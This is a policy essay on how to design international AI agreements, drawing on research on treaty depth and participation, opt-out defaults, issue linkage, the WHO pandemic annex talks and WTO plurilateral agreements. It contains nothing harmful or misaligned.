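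Gilligan gives an example of what an indispensable but reluctant state can extract. Five states pollute a shared body of water. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. State 1, one of the four, proposes a treaty under which the fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, to 1.34. State 1 cuts to 0.51, and the other three must cut to 0.11 each. If the fifth state had been like the others, those three would have had to cut only to 0.25.

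The four cleaner states still benefit from this unequal deal, which cuts total pollution from 6 units to 2.18. If they made their own treaty without the fifth state, the total would be 3.47 and all four would be worse off. The fifth state would be slightly better off outside, and it signs only because the model does not allow free-riding. So hold-up can be worth accepting, provided the reluctant state actually reduces its pollution.

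Under a critical-mass clause, a treaty takes effect only when its members account for a set share of an activity. Some clauses also require a minimum number of countries, as in the ozone and climate protocols. The share requirement gives an unstated veto to any state whose share is larger than what the threshold leaves over. If a compute agreement needed participants with 90% of the world's AI chips, any country hosting more than 10% could block it. With a two-thirds threshold, only a country hosting more than a third could. Sponsors can work out which states would hold a veto before they choose the threshold, and should accept a veto only for states without which the agreement would be useless.

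### Whether stricter agreements lose members

Gilligan mainly argued against the widespread belief that negotiators must choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave this belief its best-known form in the 1990s. One of their examples was the Mediterranean Plan, an effort to reduce marine pollution. The plan reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased, according to *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013).

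If eleven states, ranked from the keenest to limit pollution to the most reluctant, vote on one limit for all of them, the majority will settle on the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the five keenest states form the group, they will choose the limit that the third prefers, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper, meaning that they require states to depart further from what they would have done anyway. On this view, the founders should admit reluctant states only as those states become more willing.

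Gilligan objects that the result depends on giving every member the same limit. If two committed states and one reluctant state share a lake, letting the reluctant one pollute more is enough to bring it in. Letting the committed states pollute more as well would give it no further reason to join. In Gilligan's model, where limits can differ, adding a member never loosens the limits on the states that were invited before it. The proposer may loosen its own limit somewhat, but not by enough to cancel the gain from the new member.

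The history of large agreements fits this fairly well. The United States wanted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner, to be broad from the start. It began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time. Some were highly protectionist, and each could keep different tariffs. A shared currency, by contrast, requires a single policy, and Europeans planning theirs argued over whether a "hard core" should go first.

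Gilligan's argument therefore helps with some AI duties more than others. States can accept different deadlines for compute reporting or different numbers of inspections, but a definition of a serious incident is useful only if they share it. An early group of like-minded states may well write more precise definitions than 190 governments would.

Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, adjusted for how long it had been open, and compared treaties with and without a given feature.

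| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

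Specific targets seem to discourage governments from ratifying treaties, but monitoring and enforcement do not, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI agreement with checks. Treaties on globally shared resources also had about 45% fewer ratifications than those on domestic ones, as one would expect from the free-rider model.

There are two good reasons to discount the encouraging part. First, Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring or enforcement provisions, and they accept that many of these may be nominal. Nominal provisions would not deter a government from joining. Second, they looked only at treaties that exist. If negotiators weaken a text until most countries can accept it, or give up on the hardest problems, the treaties that would have deterred states never enter the sample. They say they probably underestimate how much specific duties deter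 states.

The very large figure for assistance to developing countries has a similar weakness. Negotiators are most likely to write aid into a treaty when they need developing countries to join, so some of those countries would have ratified without it. Aid still plausibly increases ratification, and the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, which benefit most from help.

A count of ratifications also gives every state equal weight. A frontier AI agreement could lose 30% of its possible members without harm, or it could fail, depending on whether the United States and China were among those that stayed out.

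Two later papers on trade give some support to starting small, at least where every founder has a veto. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge argue in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the General Agreement and the WTO became less effective at increasing trade as they gained members, because they took decisions by consensus. This is a different mechanism from the one Gilligan criticised, since members could each have their own tariffs and still be unable to decide anything new. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the trade-off in a group's initial agreement, when a large membership brings more conflicting preferences, but not in its follow-up agreements.

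All of this concerns the number of states. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* expressly excludes the number of issues from its concept of width, and the environmental study did not measure it, so neither can show whether putting three AI subjects into one treaty would reduce its membership.

### Opting in and opting out

The wording of an optional duty also greatly affects how many states accept it, as Galbraith (2013) found in *Treaty Options*, a study of how treaties let states vary their commitments. The clearest figures concern the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. The court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and many treaties contain a clause on accepting it.

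Some treaties give an international court jurisdiction over disputes unless a state makes a reservation when it joins. Van Aaken, describing a study, reports that on average 95% of parties leave that jurisdiction in place. Other treaties invite states to accept the court's jurisdiction through an additional declaration, and about 5% do so. Hyvarinen reports in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* that 80% stay in when the treaty spells out a right to opt out. The UN's climate convention has an opt-in clause, which only the Netherlands had used when Hyvarinen wrote.

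The legal choice is almost the same in each case, since every state can accept or refuse the court. Galbraith argues that behavioural economics can explain this gap, while a theory that treats states as rational calculators cannot. People tend to stay with the default, and the officials who handle treaties may do the same.

Selection could explain part of the gap. Negotiators are likely to write an opt-in clause when they expect many governments to refuse the court, and the low acceptance would then reflect the resistance that led to the clause. Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, asks how far negotiators are aware of the effects of such design choices. The more aware they are, the more of the gap selection could explain. A government that strongly opposes the court may also stay out of a treaty that includes it by default. It is then not counted among the parties,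 which pushes the 95% upward.

But selection is unlikely to explain a gap of ninety percentage points. Nearly all the parties to one set of treaties would have to welcome the court and nearly all the parties to another set would have to reject it, even though many states belong to both. Seventy-four of the UN's 193 members, or 38%, have accepted the court's jurisdiction in general through a separate declaration. So many of the governments that ignore opt-in clauses probably don't object to the court, although some may see no need to accept it twice.

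The cause may also be more ordinary than a psychological bias. Opting in takes a decision by a minister, and perhaps a vote in parliament, while staying with the default takes neither. It matters to a sponsor whether states stay out through inertia or because they dislike the duty. Making the duty the default will bring in the first group with little difficulty, but it will lead the second to enter reservations or leave the treaty.

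Hyvarinen reports that in human rights treaties, states usually join optional protocols at much higher rates than they accept opt-in clauses inside the main treaty. Both require a government to take a positive step, but a protocol is a separate document that ministers can sign at a ceremony and campaigners can name. Galbraith advises negotiators who want robust treaties to avoid opt-in clauses, use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations, and fall back on optional protocols if necessary. A modular AI agreement should therefore put each subject in its own protocol rather than in a list of opt-in clauses at the end of a framework treaty.

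Optional modules can also apply by default, with states free to opt out. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cites the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, under which a state accepted all three optional annexes unless it declared on joining that it rejected one or more of them. An AI framework could do the same with a common incident form or a standard format for test results, since few governments have strong reasons to refuse either.

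*Normative Aspects of Nudging in the International Sphere* adds that negotiators can make the opt-out less conspicuous. That would be a poor way to win acceptance of compute reporting, because defence ministries would read the text closely, and a government that found a disclosure duty hidden in one annex might refuse the others too.

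## Deciding which issues to tie together

Making a duty the default can bring in a government that has no strong objection to it. A government that would lose by accepting the duty needs something in return, and what it wants may concern a different subject. But if negotiators tie the wrong subjects together, they can fail to get agreement on either.

### A bargain in numbers

Government A wants to know how much computing power Government B has, and B wants its own experts to test A's models before release. The table gives each government's gain or loss from each agreement, compared with no agreement at all.

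| Agreement | A | B | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute reporting | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| 2. Model testing | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 as a package | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 3. Data-centre inspections | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| All three as a package | +3 | −1 | +2 |

B would reject compute reporting on its own, and A would reject model testing. As a package, the two agreements leave each government 2 better off. If A insists on adding inspections, which are worth only 1 to it, B's total falls to −1. B refuses the package, and A loses its gain of 2.

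A package can therefore pass only if every government whose consent it needs gains from the whole. An issue belongs in the package if some government would refuse the rest without it. Inspections don't belong, because both governments would sign the other two agreements without them. Even a large joint gain doesn't justify adding an issue if the package would then leave a government whose consent it needs worse off. An agreement worth 6 to A and −3 to B would add 3 to the joint total, but adding it to the first two would leave B at −1.

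Incident sharing might be worth 2 to each government, so both would sign it as a separate agreement. A could instead use it to win B's support for all three agreements, since adding it would raise B's net benefit from −1 to 1. But B would accept inspections in exchange only if it believed that A would otherwise give up incident sharing, which A also wants. Neither government would receive any incident reports while they argued.

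Side payments would remove much of the need for packages. A could buy compute reporting by paying B between 2 and 5, and B could buy model testing by paying A between 3 and 4. Inspections would still fail, because A would pay at most 1 and B would want at least 3. But governments rarely pay each other cash for concessions, so they trade one issue for another.

Real negotiators also have to guess how much the other side would gain or lose on each issue, and B has a reason to exaggerate how much compute reporting would harm it. With twenty governments, the package has to leave every one of them better off overall, and each added issue changes the balance for all of them. McKibben (2016) notes in *To Link or Not to Link?* that states also add and remove issues to shift the outcome in their own favour. A government that proposes a wider agenda may be trying to make a deal possible, or it may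 want a larger share of the gains from a deal that is already within reach.

### Linkage in negotiation, enforcement and participation

The economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes three kinds of issue linkage. In negotiation linkage, governments settle several issues in one bargain. In enforcement linkage, a government that breaks a commitment on one issue loses cooperation on another. In participation linkage, governments use something they control, such as access to their markets, to press a state into joining an agreement on a different subject.

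Sponsors can use any of these without the others. A and B could bargain over both subjects together and then sign two treaties with separate penalties. They could also negotiate the treaties years apart and attach one penalty to both.

Enforcement linkage can sustain an agreement whose own penalties are too weak to deter cheating. Suppose country B would gain 4 by cheating on compute reporting and lose 2 when country A stopped reporting in return, so it would cheat. On model testing, B would gain 2 by cheating and lose 5, so it would comply. If A ended both agreements after any breach, B could gain at most 6 and would lose 7, so it would comply with both.

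The threat on model testing was stronger than it needed to be, and linking the two issues lets the surplus help enforce cooperation on the other one. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this surplus "slack enforcement power" and finds that a single grand agreement helps when the issues are independent. It helps even more when the issues are substitutes, meaning that success on one makes the other less necessary, because a government that cheats then also loses its fallback. Linking issues can make cooperation harder when they are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. Compute figures and model tests are probably partly complements, since a government can use the figures to find out who has trained a model that needs testing.

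A shared penalty also increases the damage from mistakes. If A wrongly concludes that B has hidden a data centre, A ends the testing agreement too, even though both sides were complying with it.

### When a tie backfires

Allowing countries to bargain across issues is different from requiring them to. *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2002) uses "tie-in" for a rule that forbids single-issue agreements, and examines the effects of such a rule when three identical countries can cooperate on tariffs and cross-border pollution.

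They call full cooperation stable if no country, or pair of countries, can gain by breaking away once the others have responded. The table gives the payoffs in two of their four worked cases. Where two numbers appear, the first is the payoff for the country that leaves and the second is the payoff for each of the others.

| Arrangement | Imports matter a lot | Imports matter little |
|---|---|---|
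| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 each | 0.907 each |
| One leaves the pollution agreement only | 0.742; 0.697 | 0.936; 0.867 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep both | 0.642; 0.695 | 0.923; 0.866 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep only trade | 0.607; 0.692 | 0.859; 0.868 |
| All three cooperate on trade only | 0.696 each | 0.870 each |
| No cooperation | 0.656 each | 0.863 each |

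Tying the trade and pollution agreements together helps when imports matter a lot. Without the tie, a country can leave the pollution agreement, stay in the trade agreement and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two countries have no good way to respond, since abandoning their own pollution controls would lower their payoff slightly, from 0.697 to 0.696. With the tie, a country that leaves one agreement loses both and ends up with 0.642, so it stays.

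Where imports matter little, tying the trade and pollution agreements together does harm. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 instead of 0.907, because it loses little trade and still benefits from the others' pollution controls. Without the tie, the others would respond by dropping those controls and continuing to trade with each other, which would give them 0.868 instead of 0.866 and cut the leaver's payoff to 0.859. The country would expect this and stay. With the tie, the others can only keep both agreements or drop both. Dropping both would give them 0.863, so they keep both, and the country gains by leaving.

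In the other two cases the tie changed nothing, because full cooperation was stable with or without it, or unstable either way. Conconi and Perroni then tried 190 combinations of how much countries import and how steeply damage rises with pollution. The tie made a difference in 37% of them. In nine-tenths of those, the tie made full cooperation stable, and in the rest it made full cooperation unstable. The combinations were hypothetical, so these shares are not the odds for any real negotiation.

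In the model, three countries have identical interests, and agreements are binding once made. The countries also cannot relax the tie after one leaves, although two real governments in that position might rewrite their treaty. Some of the margins are tiny, and the results depend on how countries divide their gains. When countries could make side payments, the tie made no difference in the first case but still did harm in the second.

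The general lesson, which is more robust than the numbers, is that tying issues together works when the benefit a state would forfeit is large compared with the burden it wants to escape. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tying trade to the environment can help with small environmental problems but is more likely to hinder cooperation on something as large as climate change. In related work, Conconi adds that keeping issues separate limits punishment but can also promote broad cooperation by making partial cooperation harder to sustain.

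For AI, this suggests that governments could tie access to advanced chips to a modest duty such as reporting incidents. Tying access to a limit on training runs would be much riskier. A government that expected a decisive lead from ignoring the limit might give up its access to the chips. The remaining members would then have to keep limiting their own training runs or end the chip agreement too.

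### Tests on real negotiations

Agriculture is one of the hardest sectors for governments to open to imports, so it is a demanding test of linkage. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999, using statistics and case studies of the most important talks. Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more readily when an institution formally tied farm goods to industrial goods, as the Uruguay Round did.

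Davis explains this through domestic politics. Farmers who fear imports lobby hard, and in talks about farm goods alone they may face little opposition. A wider negotiation gives other groups, such as manufacturers who want to export, a bigger stake in the outcome and so a reason to press for concessions on farming. The institution makes the link credible, because a government can't easily accept the industrial terms and postpone the farm ones.

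The link may not have caused the concessions. Governments choose what goes into a trade round, and they may have included agriculture when they already expected concessions on it. They may also have included the disputes that were hardest to settle, in which case the comparison would understate the link's effect.

The finding also covers only one government's demands on two wealthy partners, in a field where exporters are well organised and know what they stand to gain. An AI package would need a similar group of supporters. Chip makers might lobby for compute reporting if it opened foreign markets to them, but it's harder to name an industry that would lobby for incident sharing.

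A list of signed alliances, like the count of environmental treaties, leaves out the talks that failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore added data on failed negotiations to an existing database of alliance treaties. He used matching to compare talks in which a state offered to add a second issue with otherwise similar talks in which no state did. From 1860 to 1945, an offer to add economic cooperation to the military talks raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

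This is a large effect, but matching can only account for recorded differences. A government that badly wants an ally is more likely both to offer trade and to give way on other points, and historians may have no measure of how badly it wanted one.

The result also doesn't hold for every period. In alliance talks from 1815 to 1859, offers of trade cooperation had no positive effect, perhaps because European governments had less to offer before they began building a dense network of commercial treaties in the 1860s. For AI negotiators, the closest parallel is a small group of governments with something concrete to trade, such as two rivals exchanging compute figures for access to models. The alliance data are much less informative about a conference of 190 states.

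### The Pandemic Agreement and its annex

A recent test at that scale came after COVID-19, when members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Like the Doha negotiators, they treated no part as final until every part was, according to WHO's draft of May 2024. They failed to reach consensus that month, although they had provisionally settled parts of the text.

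A year later the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted the Pandemic Agreement. It could do so because negotiators had left the hardest subject, how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the medical products that result, to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

The annex is meant to contain a bargain similar to the one between A and B. Countries where a new virus appears can supply samples and genetic sequences, and countries with a pharmaceutical industry can supply vaccines. Neither side wants to give first. Under the treaty text (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025), participating manufacturers would provide a target of 20% of their real-time production during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. All parts of the system would start at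 the same time.

Tying access to benefits follows the rule from the worked example, since each is given in exchange for the other. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, calls them "two inseparable pillars", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

The negotiators then also tied the rest of the Pandemic Agreement to the annex. No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. This delays its chapters on health workers, medicines regulators, research and supply chains, although few of them have much to do with the exchange of samples for vaccines.

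According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the Assembly had expected to consider the annex in May 2026. On 22 May, the Assembly instead extended the talks by a year. Negotiators had held nine rounds without agreement by mid-November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and the target is the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

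The main dispute is over when users of pathogen data become legally bound to give something back. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. Under the Africa Group's model, countries keep control of samples and raw data, and users accept binding obligations early. The European Union's model would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. More than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025, and nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round wanted contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

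The European Union and other industrialised countries warn that rigid contracts could slow research and lead companies to bypass the system. If companies can get sequences elsewhere, the supplying countries have less to bargain with. Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejects this argument because having data "available somewhere" is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably.

The second tie extended the delay to everything else, though it did not cause this dispute, which would probably have been just as hard to settle in a separate treaty. How much harm the delay does is debatable, because many duties in the main text apply only "as appropriate" or when a country has the resources. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

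Tying the main text to the annex also protects the countries that supply pathogens. If the main text had opened for signature in 2025, richer countries could have secured its provisions on prevention and lost some of their interest in finishing the annex. Moving the annex's subject to an optional protocol, which the agreement allows, would have let countries with large manufacturers stay out of it. The negotiators could instead have set a date on which the main text would open for signature with or without the annex. That would have limited the delay, but it would have given any government that disliked the annex a reason to wait.

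### Signs of a bargain and signs of a veto

Sponsors can check each issue against this list before they add it to a package.

| What to check | The link probably creates a bargain if | The link probably hands someone a veto if |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Every government whose consent is needed gains from the whole | A needed government gains little and can live with failure |
| Need for the issue | Someone would refuse the rest without it | Everyone would sign the rest without it |
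| Alternatives | The other side cannot get the concession elsewhere | The other side can get most of it anyway |
| Credibility | The government making the threat can afford to walk away | It needs the tied agreement as much as its target does |
| Domestic support | An organised group gains enough to argue for the concession | Only the opponents are organised |
| Timing | Both halves of the exchange start together | Unrelated duties wait too, with no end date |
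| Departures | Remaining members can drop one duty and keep the others | They must keep everything or drop everything |

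## The record in trade

Trade negotiators tried optional codes in 1979 and a compulsory package in 1994. When the next package stalled, they went back to agreements on single subjects, some for every member and some only for those that chose to join. Throughout, they had to work around the trading system's basic rule, most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. Under this rule, a government that gives one member an advantage must give it to all the others without asking for anything in return. If Canada cuts its tariff on Japanese cameras, it has to cut it on Korean ones too. A member can therefore often claim the benefits of an agreement it declined to join.

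### The Tokyo Round codes

The Tokyo Round's codes mainly dealt with obstacles to trade other than tariffs, such as subsidies, product standards and customs valuation. About a hundred countries took part in the round, but only roughly two dozen governments joined the subsidies code, counting the European Community as one.

In November 1979 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) declared that the codes did not take away any rights, including the right to MFN treatment, from countries that had not signed them. Before taxing a subsidised import, the United States checked whether the import was harming American producers, but only for countries it recognised as partners under the subsidies code. In 1980 it taxed industrial fasteners from India without this check. India had joined the code, but the United States refused to apply it to India unless India promised to restrain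 its export subsidies. India complained that this broke the MFN rule. The two governments settled in 1981, after India gave an undertaking on its subsidies, so no panel ruled on whether members could set such a condition.

Each code also had its own committee and dispute procedure, so a government whose complaint involved both a code and the GATT could choose the forum that suited it, and its opponent could argue that it had chosen the wrong one. These problems were behind the charge of fragmentation. Patel lists dissatisfaction with how the codes had worked, and a wish to deal with free riders, among the reasons for starting another round.

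The codes were still useful as drafts. Jones notes that negotiators included nearly all of these early agreements in the Uruguay Round package. Rules that a minority of members had tried out for fifteen years then applied to every member, including many governments that had never had a say in them.

### The Uruguay Round package

In the Uruguay Round, developing countries accepted new rules on intellectual property and investment in exchange for better terms on textiles and tropical products, but the two sides of the bargain ran on different timetables. Importing countries had limited textile imports by quota for decades, and they agreed to bring the trade under normal rules over ten years. They had to do so for 16% of their imports in 1995, another 17% in 1998 and another 18% in 2002, but could leave the remaining 49% until 2005. Most developing countries had to apply the intellectual property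 rules from 2000, five years before they received the largest part of what they had bargained for. An AI package that exchanged compute figures now for testing methods later would have the same weakness.

The United States and the European Community also gave other countries a strong reason to accept the package. They joined the WTO, whose founding agreement contains an updated GATT, and withdrew from the original GATT of 1947, which ended their MFN obligations under it. A country that rejected the package would have stayed in the old GATT but lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

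Diplomats who wanted to help developing countries disagreed about whether package deals did so. Patel cites Julio Lacarte Muro of Uruguay, who chaired one of the round's negotiating groups and thought a package let these countries offset losses in one area with gains in another. The head of UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, did not oppose the idea but warned that one side could again end up with 90% of the gains.

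Sponsors of an AI package could not copy the American and European exit, because no government yet depends on an AI treaty that the United States or China could threaten to leave. The nearest substitute would be a threat to withhold advanced chips or the best models, and a government would have to be willing to cut off customers who refused to sign.

### Why the Doha Round failed

Ministers meant to finish the Doha Round by 1 January 2005. Their 2003 meeting in Cancún collapsed, partly over whether to add investment, competition policy, public procurement and customs procedures to the talks. In 2004 they dropped all of these except customs procedures. In July 2008 they came close to a deal on farm and industrial goods. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, reported that positions had converged on 18 of the meeting's 20 topics. The talks broke down over the nineteenth, how far developing countries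 could raise tariffs when farm imports surged, and the round never recovered.

Critics of the single undertaking can point to that meeting, where one disputed clause held up eighteen others. Jones cites several who call the approach badly crafted and too complicated, with about 160 governments bargaining over many technical subjects at once. Another complaint is that the agenda could not take in new issues as the world economy changed.

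The main reply is that the talks failed because governments wanted incompatible things. Jones argues that separate agreements would not have ended the deadlock over market access, because large countries wanted more concessions than others were willing to make. Wolfe thought the package was indispensable for balancing concessions across so many issues. Patel wrote in 2003, too early to explain the failure, but he objected less to packages themselves than to the largest traders' control over the agenda and the conduct of the talks.

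After WTO members gave up on the package, they reached agreements on customs procedures in 2013 and on fisheries subsidies in 2022. Agriculture has stayed deadlocked for almost two decades, according to Peter Ungphakorn's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (Trade β Blog, 2026). If the package had been the main obstacle, farm talks should have progressed once members could settle them alone. This test is imperfect, because a government negotiating only about farm goods cannot win industrial concessions for its exporters in return. Most likely, the package delayed the easier subjects by several years but did not cause the dispute over farming.

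Members also link subjects when no rule requires it. In March 2026 trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, for the WTO's fourteenth ministerial conference. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that they agreed on a direction for reforming the organisation, but its formal adoption depended on a deal about customs duties on digital trade. The United States wanted a permanent ban on such duties, several developing countries opposed one, and a draft offering four to six years satisfied neither side. Some developing countries then linked the length of the ban to that of another temporary ban, on certain complaints about intellectual property. The conference adopted no decision on reform or on either ban. Separate AI texts negotiated at a single conference could stall in the same way, even if states could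 sign each one separately.

### An open agreement and a closed one

A group that goes ahead without the full membership can extend the benefits to everyone, as MFN treatment requires. It then usually needs a critical mass of participants, so that outsiders are too small to matter. The group can instead keep the benefits to itself, but in the WTO this requires every member's consent.

The Information Technology Agreement is the standard example of the open type. The 29 governments that launched it in December 1996 accounted for a little over 80% of world trade in computers, telephones, chips and similar goods. They agreed that none of them would have to cut tariffs unless participants covering about 90% of that trade had joined by April 1997. More governments joined, bringing coverage to more than 92%, and the cuts began that July. The agreement now has more than 80 members, counting each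 European Union country separately, and they account for about 97% of the trade.

The growth was not entirely voluntary, since China and several other countries joined as a condition of entering the WTO. But the founders didn't need anyone's permission to start, because each participant wrote lower tariffs into its own WTO commitments. Outsiders could export to the participants duty-free without cutting their own tariffs, which the participants could accept because outsiders accounted for so little of the trade.

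In 2015 about fifty of the members extended the agreement to 201 more products. India, which had belonged to the original agreement since 1997 and blamed it for damaging its electronics industry, stayed out of the extension. Because the extension was optional, India could refuse it without leaving the original agreement or stopping the others. An AI agreement could add new kinds of tests through optional extensions too.

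The Government Procurement Agreement limits its benefits to its parties, so they could begin without a critical mass. Jones cites an estimate that the agreement covers only about 50% of world trade. It binds roughly fifty WTO members, again counting European Union countries separately. A newcomer must negotiate with the existing parties over which ministries, cities and state companies it will open to foreign bidders. China applied in 2007 and was still negotiating more than fifteen years later. A closed agreement therefore deals with free-riding but makes it hard for a large latecomer to join.

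A closed AI club could also conflict with trade rules. If its members let only companies from member countries sell AI services in their markets, an excluded country could complain under the WTO's services agreement, which has its own MFN rule. The members would probably reply that the agreement allows exceptions for security.

### One subject for every member

Customs procedures were the first part of the Doha agenda that WTO members finished separately from the rest. The resulting Trade Facilitation Agreement commits them to moving goods across borders faster, for example by simplifying paperwork. Every member negotiated it, but some may carry it out more slowly than others.

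According to WTO guidance, developing countries sort each provision into one of three categories. They apply category A provisions as soon as the agreement takes effect, though the least developed countries have a year to do so. They apply category B provisions after a transition period, on dates each country sets. Category C provisions also take effect later, but the country must first receive money or expert help. A poor country can therefore accept the whole agreement from the first day without promising anything it cannot do.

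This flexibility didn't stop a member from withholding approval to win concessions on another issue. Ministers adopted the agreement in Bali in December 2013, alongside decisions on farming and development. Members then had until 31 July 2014 to approve the protocol that would add the agreement to WTO law. India refused because it wanted a permanent exemption from subsidy limits for its purchases of grain for the poor. Its trade minister told the Financial Times that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed in the Bali package", according to Global Issues' *South Stymies North in Global Trade Talks* (2014). Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela supported India.

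According to Schnepf (2014), in *Agriculture in the Bali Agreement*, the United States and India agreed on 13 November that the customs agreement should go ahead without conditions. In return, members would not bring cases against food stockholding programmes until they had adopted a permanent solution. The Bali text had protected these programmes only until 2017. Members adopted the protocol two weeks later. India had held up a text that it did not seriously dispute, delaying it for everyone by about four months, and received firmer protection for its grain programme.

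The agreement took effect in February 2017, once two-thirds of the members had accepted it. By June 2026 the overall implementation rate was 89%, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). About a third of the category C measures are due between 2026 and 2030.

That figure rests on what governments report about themselves. UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) compared the published rates with separate assessments in 26 developing countries. In 77% of cases, the country had done less than it had reported, though the 26 countries may not be typical. UNCTAD also finds that support for trade facilitation has fallen over the past five years, which is a serious problem for an agreement that excuses countries from some duties until they receive help. An AI agreement could borrow the three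 categories for states that cannot yet run evaluations or count their chips, but independent reviewers would have to check progress and donors would have to commit money in advance.

Fisheries negotiators instead split their subject into two stages. The Doha mandate covered subsidies that contribute to overfishing in general. In June 2022 ministers adopted the parts they could agree on, which ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing on the high seas where no organisation manages the stock. They left the harder question of how to limit subsidies that support too many boats for the second stage. The first stage took effect in September 2025.

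Negotiators put an expiry date on the first stage to keep pressure on the second. Mondaq's *First-Ever Fisheries Subsidies Agreement Enters into Force at the World Trade Organization* explains that members have four years to adopt comprehensive rules or agree unanimously to extend the agreement. Otherwise it ends in September 2029. The finished fisheries rules already apply, whereas the finished chapters in the pandemic negotiations have to wait for the unfinished annex. Members reviewed the first 34 notifications under the fisheries rules in October 2026.

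The expiry date also has a drawback, because any government that cares little about the existing bans can use the deadline to demand concessions. India has ratified the first stage, and Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026) presents this as a way to gain credibility on sustainability while keeping "full leverage" over the second. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) expects full negotiations to restart only in 2027, less than three years before the deadline, with subsidies for fleets that fish far from home as a likely sticking point.

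### The dispute over investment and e-commerce

Adding a new plurilateral agreement to WTO law means listing it in Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement. Members can do this "exclusively by consensus", so a government that would have no duties under the new agreement can still block it.

This rule has blocked the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which asks governments to publish their investment rules and simplify their permit procedures. St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, a guest column by Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, stresses how modest the agreement is, since it does not open markets to investors, protect their investments or let them sue governments. It has 131 participants, or 79% of WTO members, and 94 of them are developing countries. The participants have asked twelve times to have it added and failed each time, Trade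 β Blog reports.

In Yaoundé, India was the only member still opposed to the agreement, Türkiye and South Africa having dropped their objections. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, and Cameroon, the host, pleaded with India to let it through because it might bring investment to Africa. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, answered that adding the agreement would undermine the WTO's founding principles and the limits on its purpose. He wanted members to agree on safeguards for all plurilateral agreements before admitting any of them.

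India's legal position is strong because the consensus rule clearly allows it to refuse. Its fear about precedent is also reasonable. According to Jones, India warned earlier that small groups could go on to write rules on labour or environmental standards, which poorer exporters might then have to follow. India's claim to be defending developing countries is weaker, since most of them want this agreement.

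In Yaoundé, sixty-six WTO members, accounting for about 70% of world trade, announced that they would bring the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force among themselves while continuing to seek its addition to WTO law. The agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and customs forms. A sixty-seventh member has since joined. According to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), the United States pushed for talks on electronic commerce in 2017 but stayed out.

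The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the full text, and several of its clauses would be useful in an AI agreement:

- It takes effect after 45 acceptances. The European Union's acceptance counts as one for each of its 27 member states, so the Union and 18 others are enough.
- Any WTO member may join later, and all of them may observe the committee that runs the agreement. The text creates no duties for governments that stay out.
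- The participants copied the WTO's rules on disputes into an annex, with their own committee in place of the WTO's dispute body and arbitrators to hear appeals. The annex lapses if the agreement enters WTO law.
- When a government joins, it may declare that the agreement will not apply between itself and a particular other party.

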